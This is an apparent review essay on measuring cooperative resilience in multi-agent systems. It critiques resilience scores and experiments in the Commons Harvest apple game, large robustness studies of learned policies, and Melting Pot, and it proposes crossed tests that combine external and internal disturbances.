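Researchers can rerun a game as often as they like, which they can't do with a real attack. In three studies between 2024 and 2026, a group at the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia used Commons Harvest, a game in which agents share apple trees. It poses much the same problem as the lake with five fishers. The group took apples away, added greedy harvesters or made an agent fail.

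### The last apple on a tree

Perolat and colleagues introduced the game in 2017. Agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for every apple they reach. An apple may later regrow in the same spot, with a probability that depends on how many apples are left nearby. The table gives the probabilities for the version in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which presents a suite of games for testing agents with unfamiliar partners.

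| Apples left nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three or more | 2.5% | 40 steps |
| Two | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| One | 0.1% | 1,000 steps |
| None | 0 | Never regrows |

The wait is for a single empty spot, so if ten empty spots surround one remaining apple, the first fills after about 100 steps on average, and the others then fill faster. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes a layout with seven agents, four large patches of apples and two small ones, in which a patch can regrow completely from one apple given enough time. Once the last apple is gone, the patch stays bare for the rest of the run.

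*Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) calls the last apple in a patch "endangered". An agent standing next to one gets a reward of 1 for eating it. If the agent walks away and another agent eats the apple, the first agent gets nothing and the patch still dies. An agent benefits from leaving the apple only if every other agent leaves it too, and only after the patch has had time to regrow.

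The patches can therefore recover from a frost that leaves one apple in each, no matter how many apples it destroys. But a greedy agent can permanently kill a patch by eating its last apple.

Agents can also fire a beam that puts another agent out of play for a while. *Gossip Agents* (2026) recounts that agents trained in this kind of game first explore, then strip the trees of apples, and finally learn to use the beam on one another, which leaves few enough active harvesters for the apples to regrow. So healthy trees in a reference run don't prove that the agents have learned restraint, since some agents may be keeping the others away.

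### How the score works

In 2024, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues proposed a score for cooperative resilience, which covers resisting a disturbance as well as recovering from it. The score compares a disturbed run with a reference run on four indicators: apples per agent, living trees per agent, how equally the agents have shared the apples, and how hungry they are. For each indicator and each disturbance, it is

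J = (tᵢ + F × Δt_f + G × Δt_r) / (tᵢ + Δt_f + Δt_r).

Here tᵢ is the step at which the disturbance begins, Δt_f is the time from then until the indicator's lowest point, and Δt_r is the time from the lowest point to the end of the recovery period. F, the failure profile, is the indicator's total during the decline divided by the reference run's total over the same steps. G, the recovery profile, is the same ratio for the recovery period. A profile of 1 means the group did as well as in the reference run.

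Suppose apples vanish at step 250 of a 1,000-step run, the stock reaches its lowest point at step 350, and the group has 60 percent of the reference stock during the decline and 90 percent during the recovery. Then Δt_f is 100, Δt_r is 650, and

J = (250 + 0.6 × 100 + 0.9 × 650) / 1,000 = 0.895.

If the apples vanish at step 750 instead and the lowest point comes at step 850, with the same two profiles, the score rises to (750 + 60 + 135) / 1,000 = 0.945. The group has coped no better. The score is higher because the formula counts every step before the disturbance as perfect performance. A group that lost everything at the onset and never recovered would score 0.25 if the disturbance came at step 250 and 0.75 if it came at step 750.

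Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues took the formula from Ayyub's *Systems Resilience for Multihazard Environments* (2014), which is about natural disasters. The formula counts the time before the disturbance, which makes sense for a bridge because its years of service before an earthquake are a benefit. In a game, the researchers choose when the disturbance begins, so two scores are comparable only if the disturbances start at the same step and the runs last equally long.

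When a run contains several disturbances, the method combines the scores for two successive ones, J₁ and J₂, as

(J₁ + J₂)/2 × (1 + J₂ − J₁),

and then repeats this with the next. The second factor raises the result if the group did better the second time, which is meant to capture learning. But the result can also rise without any learning. Suppose the group in the early case also loses apples at step 50, reaches a lowest point at step 150 and recovers until step 250, again with profiles of 0.6 and 0.9. Counting tᵢ from the start of the run, this earlier disturbance scores 0.80 and the later one 0.895, as before. The combined score is 0.928, so the group looks more resilient for having suffered an extra disturbance.

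The last step combines the four indicators by their harmonic mean, which pulls the result towards the lowest value, so a group can't make up for a very unequal harvest by collecting many apples. A group that scores 0.9 on three indicators and 0.3 on the fourth gets 0.6, compared with 0.75 for an ordinary average.

In their 2025 and 2026 papers, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues write the formula for the profiles differently, as the sum over time of the ratio between the disturbed and the reference run, without dividing by the number of steps. That formula gives about 386 for the case that should score 0.895. Their published scores are far smaller, so they presumably did divide by the number of steps, and the 2024 formula is the better starting point for reproducing them.

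### Vanishing apples and greedy bots

The 2024 experiments applied both kinds of disturbance to two kinds of agent. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues trained the first kind by reinforcement learning, giving each agent its own policy and a reward of 1 per apple. Training took 769 runs, none of which deliberately included the disturbances used later. The second kind ran on GPT-4, which had no training in the game. GPT-4 received a written description of what each agent could see, and the agents planned and moved in turns.

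The external disturbance removed each apple with a probability of 30, 50 or 70 percent, but always left at least one on every tree. It happened once (at step 250), twice (at steps 50 and 250) or three times (at steps 50, 250 and 400). Combining the three probabilities with the three schedules gives nine conditions. For the internal disturbance, two bots that harvested unsustainably joined the group at step 100 and stayed for 25, 50 or 75 steps.

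The trained agents generally scored higher than the GPT-4 agents when apples vanished, but the GPT-4 agents scored higher in all three conditions with bots. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that a sudden shortage was partly familiar to the trained agents, which had encountered trees with few apples in training, whereas the GPT-4 agents did not fully account for how their harvesting depleted the trees. They also suggest that the trained agents failed to adjust to the bots. The trained agents' apple stock kept falling at the same rate after the bots had left, while the GPT-4 agents' stock moved back towards the reference run.

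If this reversal is real, a designer can't use a group's response to a drought to predict its response to a cheat. But there are several reasons to doubt that the reversal is real.

Each curve averages only five runs. If the two kinds of agent were equally good and the three bot conditions were independent, the GPT-4 agents would score higher in all three about one time in eight. The scores for vanishing apples are also uneven. When apples vanished twice, the trained agents scored lower with a 30 percent loss than with a 50 percent loss. With a 30 percent loss, they scored higher after three disturbances than after two. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues, who call their results preliminary, attribute the higher score after three disturbances to the part of the score that rewards improvement, and describe it as a sign of adaptive capacity. But that part can rise without adaptation, as in the example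 with 0.928. The trained agents also used feedforward networks, which keep no memory of earlier steps, so they couldn't have learned from the first loss unless training continued during the test.

The two disturbances were not matched in severity either. A 70 percent loss of apples is fixed, but the damage two bots do in 75 steps depends on where they walk and what the other agents do. More importantly, the bots could permanently destroy a tree by eating its last apple, while the simulated frost always left at least one. The GPT-4 agents may have coped better with lost trees than with sparse ones, which would be a difference between permanent and reversible damage rather than between internal and external disturbances.

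The different starting times make it harder to compare the two disturbances. In a 1,000-step run, a group that collapsed completely would score 0.25 if the disturbance began at step 250 and 0.10 if it began at step 100. This timing difference can't produce the reversal by itself, because the trained agents and the GPT-4 agents faced the bots at corresponding times. It might contribute if GPT-4 groups, which harvested quickly, still had healthy trees when the bots arrived but not when the apples vanished.

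The bots' visits differed slightly between the two kinds of agent. The GPT-4 game ran in rounds, so the researchers converted steps into rounds, but they used two different rates. They counted ten steps to a round for the starting times, so step 100 became round 10, and five steps to a round for the length of the visit, so 25 steps became five rounds. The bots therefore stayed twice as long in the GPT-4 game as they would have at ten steps to a round, but they moved only half the time. That may have kept their total harvest similar, but it gave the trees more time to regrow and the agents more time to react.

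Another possibility is that the GPT-4 agents' fast harvesting made the bots look less harmful. Each group's score in this study depends on how it did in the reference runs, which had no disturbance, and a group that would strip its trees anyway loses less when bots strip them first. This is the reverse of the problem with the timid fishers, because here doing poorly without a disturbance improves a group's score.

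It is also unclear whether the bots were an internal disturbance. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues call them one because the harm comes from uncooperative behaviour and not from the environment. But the bots come from outside and leave after 75 steps at most, so, as with the newcomer on the lake, their behaviour is internal only if they count as members while they are there. They could reasonably count as intruders instead, in which case the experiments compare two external disturbances, one caused by nature and the other by the bots.

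The trained agents' weaker showing against the bots is a little surprising given the beam, since *Gossip Agents* describes exclusion as how trained groups end up protecting their apples. In the 2024 version, the beam moved its target far from the trees, which would have worked well against a greedy bot. Agents that learned to use it on familiar competitors might not have recognised the bots as a greater threat, or 769 training runs may have been too few to learn to use it at all. Replays with the beam switched off would show whether it played any part.

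### People, GPT-4 and a permanent bot

In December 2025, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents, each with and without communication. The people controlled their agents by keyboard and, like the artificial agents, saw only the area around them. They knew that each tree would disappear once its last apple was gone. When communication was on, people could exchange short voice messages while playing, and GPT-4 agents could send up to 50 words per turn.

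The orchard had six trees with room for 64 apples. The nine conditions again combined one, two or three losses of apples with probabilities of 30, 50 and 70 percent. An overharvesting bot played throughout all nine.

People scored higher than GPT-4 agents throughout, and communication improved people's scores only slightly. Without communication, the GPT-4 agents' scores fell sharply as the losses became larger and more frequent. With communication, the agents' scores held up in several intermediate conditions and dropped steeply only when the losses were both large and frequent.

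Because the bot was present in every condition, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two kinds of disturbance. Comparing the nine conditions shows how groups handled vanishing apples with a greedy bot among them, but not how they would have handled either one alone. A group might have kept its trees because its members responded to the losses by taking less, or because they kept the bot away from the last apples.

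Every group began with the mildest condition and ended with the harshest, so people had the most practice when the losses were worst. Their scores may have stayed steady because their growing skill offset the growing difficulty. The GPT-4 agents also had a chance to learn, because after each condition they answered 20 questions about what had happened and carried the resulting memories into the next. Their performance still declined when they could not communicate.

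The researchers also replaced each group's own reference with a single one for all four, because comparing a careless group with its own undisturbed behaviour would have made it look good. For each indicator, the shared reference is the median of the four groups' typical values. This allows comparisons between groups, but the score no longer isolates the effect of a disturbance. Suppose the groups typically have 40, 36, 16 and 12 apples. The shared reference is 26, so a group with a steady 36 apples has profiles of about 1.38, and one with a steady 12 has profiles of about 0.46, even if no disturbance has affected either group. Part of the human lead may therefore come from leaving more apples on the trees at all times.

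People and GPT-4 agents went about equally long between apples, but people left more apples and more trees. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues think this is plausibly because people spared the last apple on a tree and GPT-4 agents did not. If so, the GPT-4 agents could have kept more trees without waiting much longer between apples.

Messages helped the GPT-4 agents. Both people and GPT-4 agents mostly told one another what they saw, and they rarely proposed a joint strategy, made explicit agreements or discussed those agreements. The benefit may have come mainly from knowing the state of distant trees, which would help against vanishing apples as much as against a greedy bot.

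People then played a longer version, with 1,000 steps instead of 250 and slower regrowth. The GPT-4 agents did not take part because they had been running out of apples before step 250. People scored above 0.79 in all nine conditions when they could communicate. Their scores without communication dropped noticeably in only one condition, which had three mild losses. In that condition, the number of apples fell to about a quarter of the maximum, but about 60 percent of the trees survived. Most of the missing trees probably died because a player or the bot ate the last apple, since the simulated losses skipped any tree with only one apple left.

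Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that the weaknesses of their GPT-4 agents may extend to other language-model agents that plan, reflect and keep memories. Results from one model from 2023 are limited evidence for such a broad generalization, and the cooperative GPT-5-mini groups studied by Kulshreshtha and colleagues did sustain their fishery.

### Rewards learned from vanishing apples

In the third study, *Learning Reward Functions for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) used the score to train agents. They looked for a reward that would make agents resilient without anyone having to specify resilient behaviour. In their small version of the game, two agents share one tree with 16 apples and can see the whole grid.

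1. Two agents moved at random in 500 runs of 1,000 steps. Halfway through each run some apples vanished, but at least one always remained.
2. The researchers computed the resilience score of every run and ranked the runs by it.
3. A program searched for a reward function that would give the higher-ranked runs a larger total reward.
4. New agents trained with this reward plus their own reward for eating apples. The researchers call this combination the hybrid strategy.

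In the third step, the program compares pairs of runs. For a better run *i* and a worse run *j*, the penalty is

max(0, δ − (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)),

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the total rewards that the candidate function gives to the two runs, and δ is the margin by which the better run should win. With δ at 1, totals of 12 and 11.6 leave a penalty of 0.6, and totals of 12 and 10 leave none. The program adjusts the reward function to make the sum of these penalties as small as possible.

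The researchers tried 27 ways of doing this. Some produced agents that scored high on resilience but ate very little, so the researchers also considered how much the agents ate, how often they took the last apple and how much the results varied. The version they chose is a weighted sum of features selected by hand, with weights determined by the ranking of the runs. The resulting reward favours staying near apples and away from the other agent. Choosing such features requires knowledge of the game, so the method did not discover resilience from scratch.

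The agents then faced three disturbances in each 5,000-step run.

| Step | What happens | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,250 | Apples vanish | External |
| From 2,500 | Apples regrow more slowly for a while | External |
| 3,750 to 3,900 | One agent moves at random | Internal (agent failure) |

The reward was learned only from runs with vanishing apples, which did not include slower regrowth or a failing agent. Testing on these two disturbances is therefore more demanding than repeating the conditions used for the ranking.

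Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compared the hybrid strategy with three baselines over 500 runs. The first was a pair of agents that moved at random. The second used PPO, the same learning algorithm as the hybrid strategy, but with the usual reward of 1 per apple. The third was QMIX, which trains a team by combining its members' estimates of future reward into one estimate for the team. With a reward of 1 per apple, the QMIX agents tended to settle in places without apples, so the researchers raised their reward to 10 per apple.

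Agents with the hybrid strategy took the last apple in 66 of 500 runs (13.2 percent). They ate more apples and kept the tree alive longer than all three baselines, both by statistically significant margins. Their resilience score was significantly higher than those of the random and ordinary PPO agents, but not significantly higher than that of the QMIX agents.

That last result is awkward because the hybrid strategy's reward function was learned from a ranking by resilience score. With 500 runs, a large and consistent advantage over QMIX would probably have shown up. One possible explanation is that the QMIX agents, which ate less, had less to lose when apples vanished. The learned reward improved how the agents managed the tree, but the evidence that it made them more resilient than an existing method is weak.

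These results also provide little evidence about internal disturbances. All three events happen in the same run, so a good result could come entirely from handling the two external ones. The failing agent moves at random for only 150 of 5,000 steps, after three-quarters of the run has passed. A pair that has eaten the last apple by then isn't tested on the failure, and a pair with a full tree can withstand 150 random steps. An agent moving at random also doesn't seek out the last apple, as a greedy one might, so a pair that can handle this failure can't be assumed to handle the bots of the 2024 study.

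A larger version had four agents and three trees. Apples vanished once, at step 300 of 2,000, and there was no internal disturbance. The table gives averages over 50 runs, except in the last column.

| Agents | Resilience score | Apples eaten | Steps survived | Runs in which they took the last apple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hybrid strategy | 0.889 | 22.9 | 1,923 | 6 of 50 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.814 | 16.7 | 1,450 | 25 of 50 |
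| Random | 0.274 | 14.5 | 760 | 50 of 50 |

Here too, the hybrid strategy lasted significantly longer than ordinary PPO and earned significantly more, but the difference in resilience could be due to chance. Resilience scores varied widely from run to run, with standard deviations of about 0.4 and 0.5 for these two groups. Survival time and what happened to the last apple showed the benefit more clearly than the resilience score.

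Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues acknowledge that calculating the score requires knowing when the disturbance began. That is easy for vanishing apples, because the experimenter removes them. It is much harder for the fisher who always lands 12 tons while his honest neighbours land 10 on average. If the group dates his defection from the month somebody notices it, the formula counts all earlier damage as normal performance, so catching him later makes the group appear more resilient.

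## Testing learned policies against both kinds

The apple-tree experiments compared external and internal disturbances in a single game, sometimes with only five runs per condition. Li and colleagues ran by far the largest set of tests, reporting 82,620 experiments on learned policies for 18 tasks. They find that a good score under one type of disturbance predicts the score under another less reliably than one might expect.

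### How the 82,620 experiments work

The tasks involve two robot hands handling objects, small groups of drones, road traffic and voltage control in power grids. For each task, Li and colleagues trained policies with 34 settings, such as different learning rates. They repeated each training run with five random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in a run. This produced 3,060 policies, each evaluated 27 times: once without any disturbance, 13 times for robustness and 13 times for resilience. The study took about 230,000 hours of computing on graphics cards.

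Robustness and resilience have separate formulas:

J_robust(π) = E over u [ E over s₀ [ sum over t of γᵗ × rₜ ] ], with u switched on

J_resilience(π) = E over u [ E over s_u [ sum over t of γᵗ × rₜ ] ], with u switched off

Here E is an average, u is a disturbance from the uncertainty set, s₀ is a normal starting state and s_u is a state caused by the disturbance. The team earns reward rₜ at step t, counted from the start of the scored run. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count less.

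The choice of γ can decide which policy looks more resilient. In the earlier drought example, the fishers who took half the stock landed 30 tons every month, while those who left 50 tons landed 10 tons in the first month and 50 tons every month after that. With γ at 0.9, the discounted totals are 300 and 460 tons. With γ at 0.3, they are about 43 and 31 tons, so the ranking reverses.

The two scores also depend on each other, because each policy's resilience run starts from the state that its own disturbed run reached. A policy that withstands the disturbance well may therefore start its resilience run from an easier state.

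Two cases with drones show how the scores can still come apart. In one task, two drones fly to separate goals. With noisy observations they get close but can't hold their positions, and once the noise stops they fly there accurately. In the other, two drones reach a shared goal despite extra and larger obstacles. But when a new run starts from where the disturbed run left them, close to the goal, one accelerates too fast and overshoots, and both then struggle to settle. (The appendix appears to have swapped the headings of these two cases.)

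Li and colleagues attribute the overshooting to the unusually short distance to the goal, so the obstacles may have little to do with it. The drones might overshoot in the same way in a run without any disturbance that started at that distance. A resilience test should include that run for comparison.

### Sorting the 13 conditions by origin

Li and colleagues sort disturbances by what they alter (observations, actions or the environment) and by whether they affect one agent or all agents. These categories only partly match the external and internal kinds.

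| What the test alters | Conditions | Closest kind | Where the match fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent's actions | 3 | Internal | A gust of wind can push a single drone off course |
| All agents' actions | 3 | Unclear | The cause may be wind or a fault in shared software |
| One agent's observations | 3 | Internal | Glare can blind one working camera |
| All agents' observations | 3 | External | A bad update can distort every sensor |
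| The environment | 1 | External | Some of the altered settings belong to the agents or the scoring |

Each group of three contains random noise, an attack that does the most immediate harm at each step, and an attack trained to do lasting damage. The random noise resembles an agent failure, and the two attacks resemble a hijacked member. None of the three involves an agent defecting or misleading its partners for its own benefit, because all the agents share one reward and none can gain at the team's expense.

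The single environmental condition mixes external disturbances with other changes. For each policy, Li and colleagues drew 50 combinations of altered settings and reported the worst result, although their formula for robustness takes an average. The settings include external ones, such as the number of obstacles, vehicles' top speed and the demand for electricity, but also a bias in the agents' control actions and the size of some rewards. Changing a reward can lower a robot hand's score even if the hand turns an object exactly as before.

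### Whether a good score carries over

Li and colleagues measured the Pearson correlation between conditions, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when policies that do well in one condition also do well in the other. Correlations were lower between observation, action and environment disturbances than within the observation and action groups. They also differed significantly between disturbances to one agent and disturbances to all agents. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness and resilience do not generalise across these categories, and in one heading they call the three types "uncorrelated". But they tested whether some correlations are lower than others, and a lower correlation can still be well above zero.

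The statistics also make the results look stronger than they are. Thirteen conditions form 78 pairs, but the figures reported for the comparison of the three types imply 156 correlations, so each pair was apparently counted twice. If each pair were counted once, the difference between types would still be significant (p would be about 0.01 for robustness), but not at the reported level of 0.001. The comparison of one agent with all agents seems to have a similar problem, and its weaker result might not remain significant after correction.

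A correlation compares policies with one another and does not measure how well any of them copes with disturbances. If three policies score 90, 80 and 70 with noisy actions and 9, 8 and 7 in fog, the correlation is 1, although all three fail in fog. If they score 90, 91 and 92 with noisy actions and 92, 90 and 91 in fog, the correlation is −0.5, although all three cope well with both.

Li and colleagues trained the policies in these comparisons without any disturbances, so the results can't show whether training in fog would have prepared a policy for a faulty partner.

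Part of the pattern comes from the learning algorithms. MADDPG, Lowe and colleagues' method in which each agent's critic takes every agent's actions as input, was more robust to disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to disturbed observations. Li and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that MADDPG benefits from the random noise it adds to actions throughout training. They attribute the other two algorithms' success to a critic with access to team-wide information, but this explanation is incomplete because MADDPG has such a critic too.

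Differences in severity may explain another part. Under mild disturbances, the policies with the best normal performance also tended to be the most robust and resilient, but this link weakened as the disturbances did more damage. Two conditions may therefore rank policies differently because one is harsher. The paper is also unclear about the strength of one attack. In the main text, an adversary controls a single agent's actions 20 percent of the time, but in the appendix, a trained adversary controls them all the time.

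The evidence on external disturbances in particular is limited. Only 12 of the 78 pairs compare the environment with anything else, and all 12 use the same mixed condition. Li and colleagues' advice to test observations, actions and the environment separately is sound, because a result for one may not carry over to the others. But their data do not establish that external and internal disturbances require different policies. They also applied each disturbance separately, so the study doesn't show what happens when two occur together.

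### Unfamiliar partners in a familiar place

Melting Pot, the suite that includes the apple game, tests agents with partners that have their own habits, a form of internal change that Li and colleagues left out. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* summarises the method as "Substrate + Background Population = Scenario". The substrate is the physical setting, including the map, objects and laws of physics. The background population consists of partners that the agents under test have never met. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes an enlarged version with more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios.

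On the lake, five fishers would train together for as long as their designers like. The tester would then stop their learning, replace some of them with strangers and run the same lake again. The score is the average reward of the remaining original fishers. The scenario is in resident mode if they outnumber the strangers and in visitor mode if the strangers outnumber them. The original suite also has a universalization mode, in which copies of a single agent fill every place, so an agent that never cleans the river because others do it would fail.

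The lake is the same as in training, so any drop in the fishers' reward comes from fishing with strangers. The 2021 paper averages the strangers' policies into the transition rule and the rewards, much as the formula for T does, but the tester still knows that only the partners have changed.

Because the lake is kept fixed, the test also has no droughts. The strangers are present from the first step, so the test has no period before the disturbance and no recovery after it. A stranger may not even be a disturbance, since he may be more careful than the fisher he replaced.

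The score also leaves out the strangers' rewards, so a group can score well by exploiting them. Agapiou and colleagues suggest using the strangers' average reward as a secondary measure.

They also rescale rewards so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The comparison includes an agent that acts at random and an exploiter, which trains directly on the test scenario. The rescaled scores are sometimes misleading. In several scenarios, the exploiter did no better than the random agent. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat every other agent because it stayed out of the way of competent partners. In a game called Coins, the random agent did so badly that all the trained agents appeared successful, although none had learned to cooperate. Testers should therefore publish the raw rewards as well.

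Researchers still use the suite. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for working with unfamiliar partners who keep moving out of view. The agent estimates where its partner is and what the partner will probably do next. It had the highest average score among the methods compared, both in a Melting Pot substrate and in two other games.

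Their results also suggest that an agent's advantage with new partners depends on the layout, so testing in only one layout can mislead. With 12 partners it had not met in training, the agent scored 249 in an open layout, compared with 165.5 for the next-best method. In another layout the scores were 25.4 and 24.0, a gap well within the margin of error.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) treats new settings and new partners as two separate axes of generalisation for language-model agents. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, go further and vary both the environment's rules and the team's makeup. Their version of the apple game has about 60 million possible sets of rules for how each apple's colour and ripeness affect its value and how fast it regrows. The players aren't told the rules, but a team plays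 five trials under the same set, so its members can work them out.

Eight recent language models played this apple game and a river-cleaning game in teams of five copies of the same model. Learning the rules often raised their rewards but did not reliably sustain cooperation. In the river game, fewer and fewer agents cleaned, and in the apple game, every team eventually ran out of apples. In a mixed team of five different models, one cooperative agent kept the river clean enough by sacrificing some of its own reward, but it could not stop the apples from running out.

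These experiments vary both the environment and the partners, but every run uses unfamiliar rules, so Guo and colleagues can't tell how much of the damage came from the new rules, how much from the partners, and how much from the combination. They also tested each model on only three sets of rules per game.

### Crossing the two kinds in one test

A crossed test fills this gap by running the same policies with no disturbance, with each disturbance alone, and with both. In the lake example, the external disturbance could be a drought and the internal one could be one greedy fisher.

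The tester first decides what is inside the system and what is outside it. The five boats, their sonars and their radios might be inside, and the water, the fish and the buyers outside. The tester then labels every disturbance as internal or external before the first run, so that nobody can reclassify a noisy sonar after seeing the results.

The smallest grid has four cells: neither disturbance, drought only, greedy fisher only, and both. The disturbances should start at the same step and last equally long wherever they appear, because the apple experiments showed that different starting times can distort a score. The greedy fisher should replace one of the five so that the group stays the same size.

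The two disturbances need to be equally severe, and it is better to match them by the losses a chosen reference policy suffers than by their size. Suppose the reference group leaves 50 tons of fish in the lake each month and shares the rest equally, and the tester counts the catch of the four honest fishers, normally 40 tons a month. A drought that kills 40 tons cuts their catch that month to 8 tons. A greedy fisher who once takes 20 tons more than his share leaves 30 tons in the lake, which grow to 60, so the honest four catch 8 tons the following month. Each disturbance reduces their catch by 32 tons, although the drought removed twice as many fish.

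This match is useful because it holds only for the reference policy. If another policy loses 10 tons to the drought and 60 to the greedy fisher, the difference reflects that policy's own weakness. The damage from the two disturbances should also be equally reversible, which it was not in the apple experiments.

Some disturbances must be reserved for testing. For example, the policies might train with droughts and greedy partners, and then be tested with slower breeding and a partner who lies about the stock. A learned attacker should train against the finished policy, as in the Go experiments.

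The tester also has to choose between policies without using the disturbances reserved for the final test. Li and colleagues recommend saving whichever version of a policy has the best combined score for normal performance, robustness and resilience. That is reasonable during development, but the same scores then overstate how well the chosen version would handle new disturbances. *PopGen* (2026) uses language models to create training partners without giving those models any information about how the partners in the final test behave. Its results include each run's reward with the worst of those test partners.

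Testers need to measure performance both during and after the disturbance, and the result depends on where they divide the two periods. In the drought month, the honest fishers keep 20 percent of their normal catch, and they return to 100 percent the next month. When the greedy fisher overfishes, they keep 100 percent that month and drop to 20 percent the month after. If the tester divides the run when the disturbance ends, the same loss looks like poor robustness in the first case and poor resilience in the second. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues avoid this by dividing the run at the lowest point of performance. Publishing the whole month-by-month curve lets readers check the results under either division.

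Finally, the tester repeats the tests in all four cells for each of several policies trained from different seeds. A thousand test runs of one policy give a precise score for that policy but don't show whether another training run would produce an equally good one.

### When the joint loss exceeds the sum

Suppose the crossed test gives these results, with normal performance set to 100.

| | No greedy fisher | Greedy fisher |
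| --- | --- | --- |
| No drought | 100 | 80 |
| Drought | 85 | 50 |

The drought alone costs 15 points and the greedy fisher alone costs 20. If the losses simply added up, both together would cost 35 points and leave a score of 65. The actual score is 50, a loss of 50 points, so the combination costs 15 points more than the sum. This excess is the interaction:

interaction = joint loss − external loss − internal loss = 50 − 15 − 20 = 15

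Testing the two disturbances separately would have missed those 15 points. The tester can use the interaction to narrow the search for a mechanism, though it does not identify one. For example, the drought may have raised the price of fish and led other fishers to overfish as well.

Losses can also be combined as proportions instead of added. The drought leaves 85 percent of normal performance and the greedy fisher leaves 80 percent, so if each took its usual proportion, the joint score would be 68. By that standard, the excess loss is 18 points. The choice of method can change whether an interaction appears, and also its sign. A joint score of 68 shows no interaction when losses are combined as proportions, but when they are added, the joint loss is 3 points smaller than the sum. The tester should therefore choose the method in advance. Neither method suits very large losses, because a group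 that has already lost everything can't lose any more.

The interaction between the two disturbances can be extreme, as in the lake example. Over twelve months, the four honest members of the group that leaves 50 tons normally land 480 tons. If a drought in the first month leaves only 30 tons in the lake, they land 408 tons, or 85 percent of their normal catch. If one member instead takes 26 tons more than his share that month, they land about 437 tons, or 91 percent. If both happen, the honest members take nothing in the first month, but the greedy one takes 26 of the 30 tons. The stock cannot recover from the 4 tons left, because it never recovers below 5 tons, so the honest four land nothing all year.

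An interaction takes more runs to measure than a single score because it combines the random error of four cells. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, five independent runs per cell give each cell's average a standard error of about 4.5 points. The standard error of the interaction is twice that, about 9 points, so an interaction of 15 points could be due to chance. Twenty runs per cell would halve the interaction's standard error to about 4.5 points. Using the same trained policies in all four cells usually helps, since a policy's overall quality affects all four scores and largely cancels out of the interaction.

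### Which cells to run first

A full grid may take too much computing time. With four external and four internal disturbances at three strengths each, plus an option of none for each kind, it has 13 × 13 = 169 cells. The experiments by Li and colleagues averaged about 2.8 hours of computing each. At that rate, testing five trained policies in every cell would take about 2,350 hours for a single task, and testing twenty would take four times as long.

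That estimate is probably too high, because the average includes training time. A tester can train each policy once and use it in every cell, although learned attackers need their own training. The tester can also start with one moderate strength per disturbance, which reduces the grid to 25 cells, or about 350 hours.

The first four of those 25 cells to run should be the reference cell, one with an external disturbance, one with an internal disturbance, and one that combines the two. These take about 56 hours with five policies. It is best to start with a pair in which the external disturbance could plausibly cause or worsen the internal one, such as a drought and a greedy fisher. If the interaction is large but uncertain, the money is better spent on more training seeds for these four cells than on new disturbances.

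The tester runs the remaining joint cells next, before the remaining single ones. If a policy scores 97 with both disturbances, the tester can usually move on from that pair. If it scores 50, the tester needs the two single cells to find out why. Starting with the single cells is riskier, since a tester who saw only the scores of 85 and 91 would have had little reason to expect the collapse on the lake.

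This shortcut can fail when two disturbances offset each other. A boat that breaks down during a drought catches nothing, which spares the stock and may hide the damage that either disturbance would do alone. The tester should also run each disturbance alone for a few randomly chosen pairs that passed. The tester can try higher strengths after finding out which pairs matter at moderate ones.
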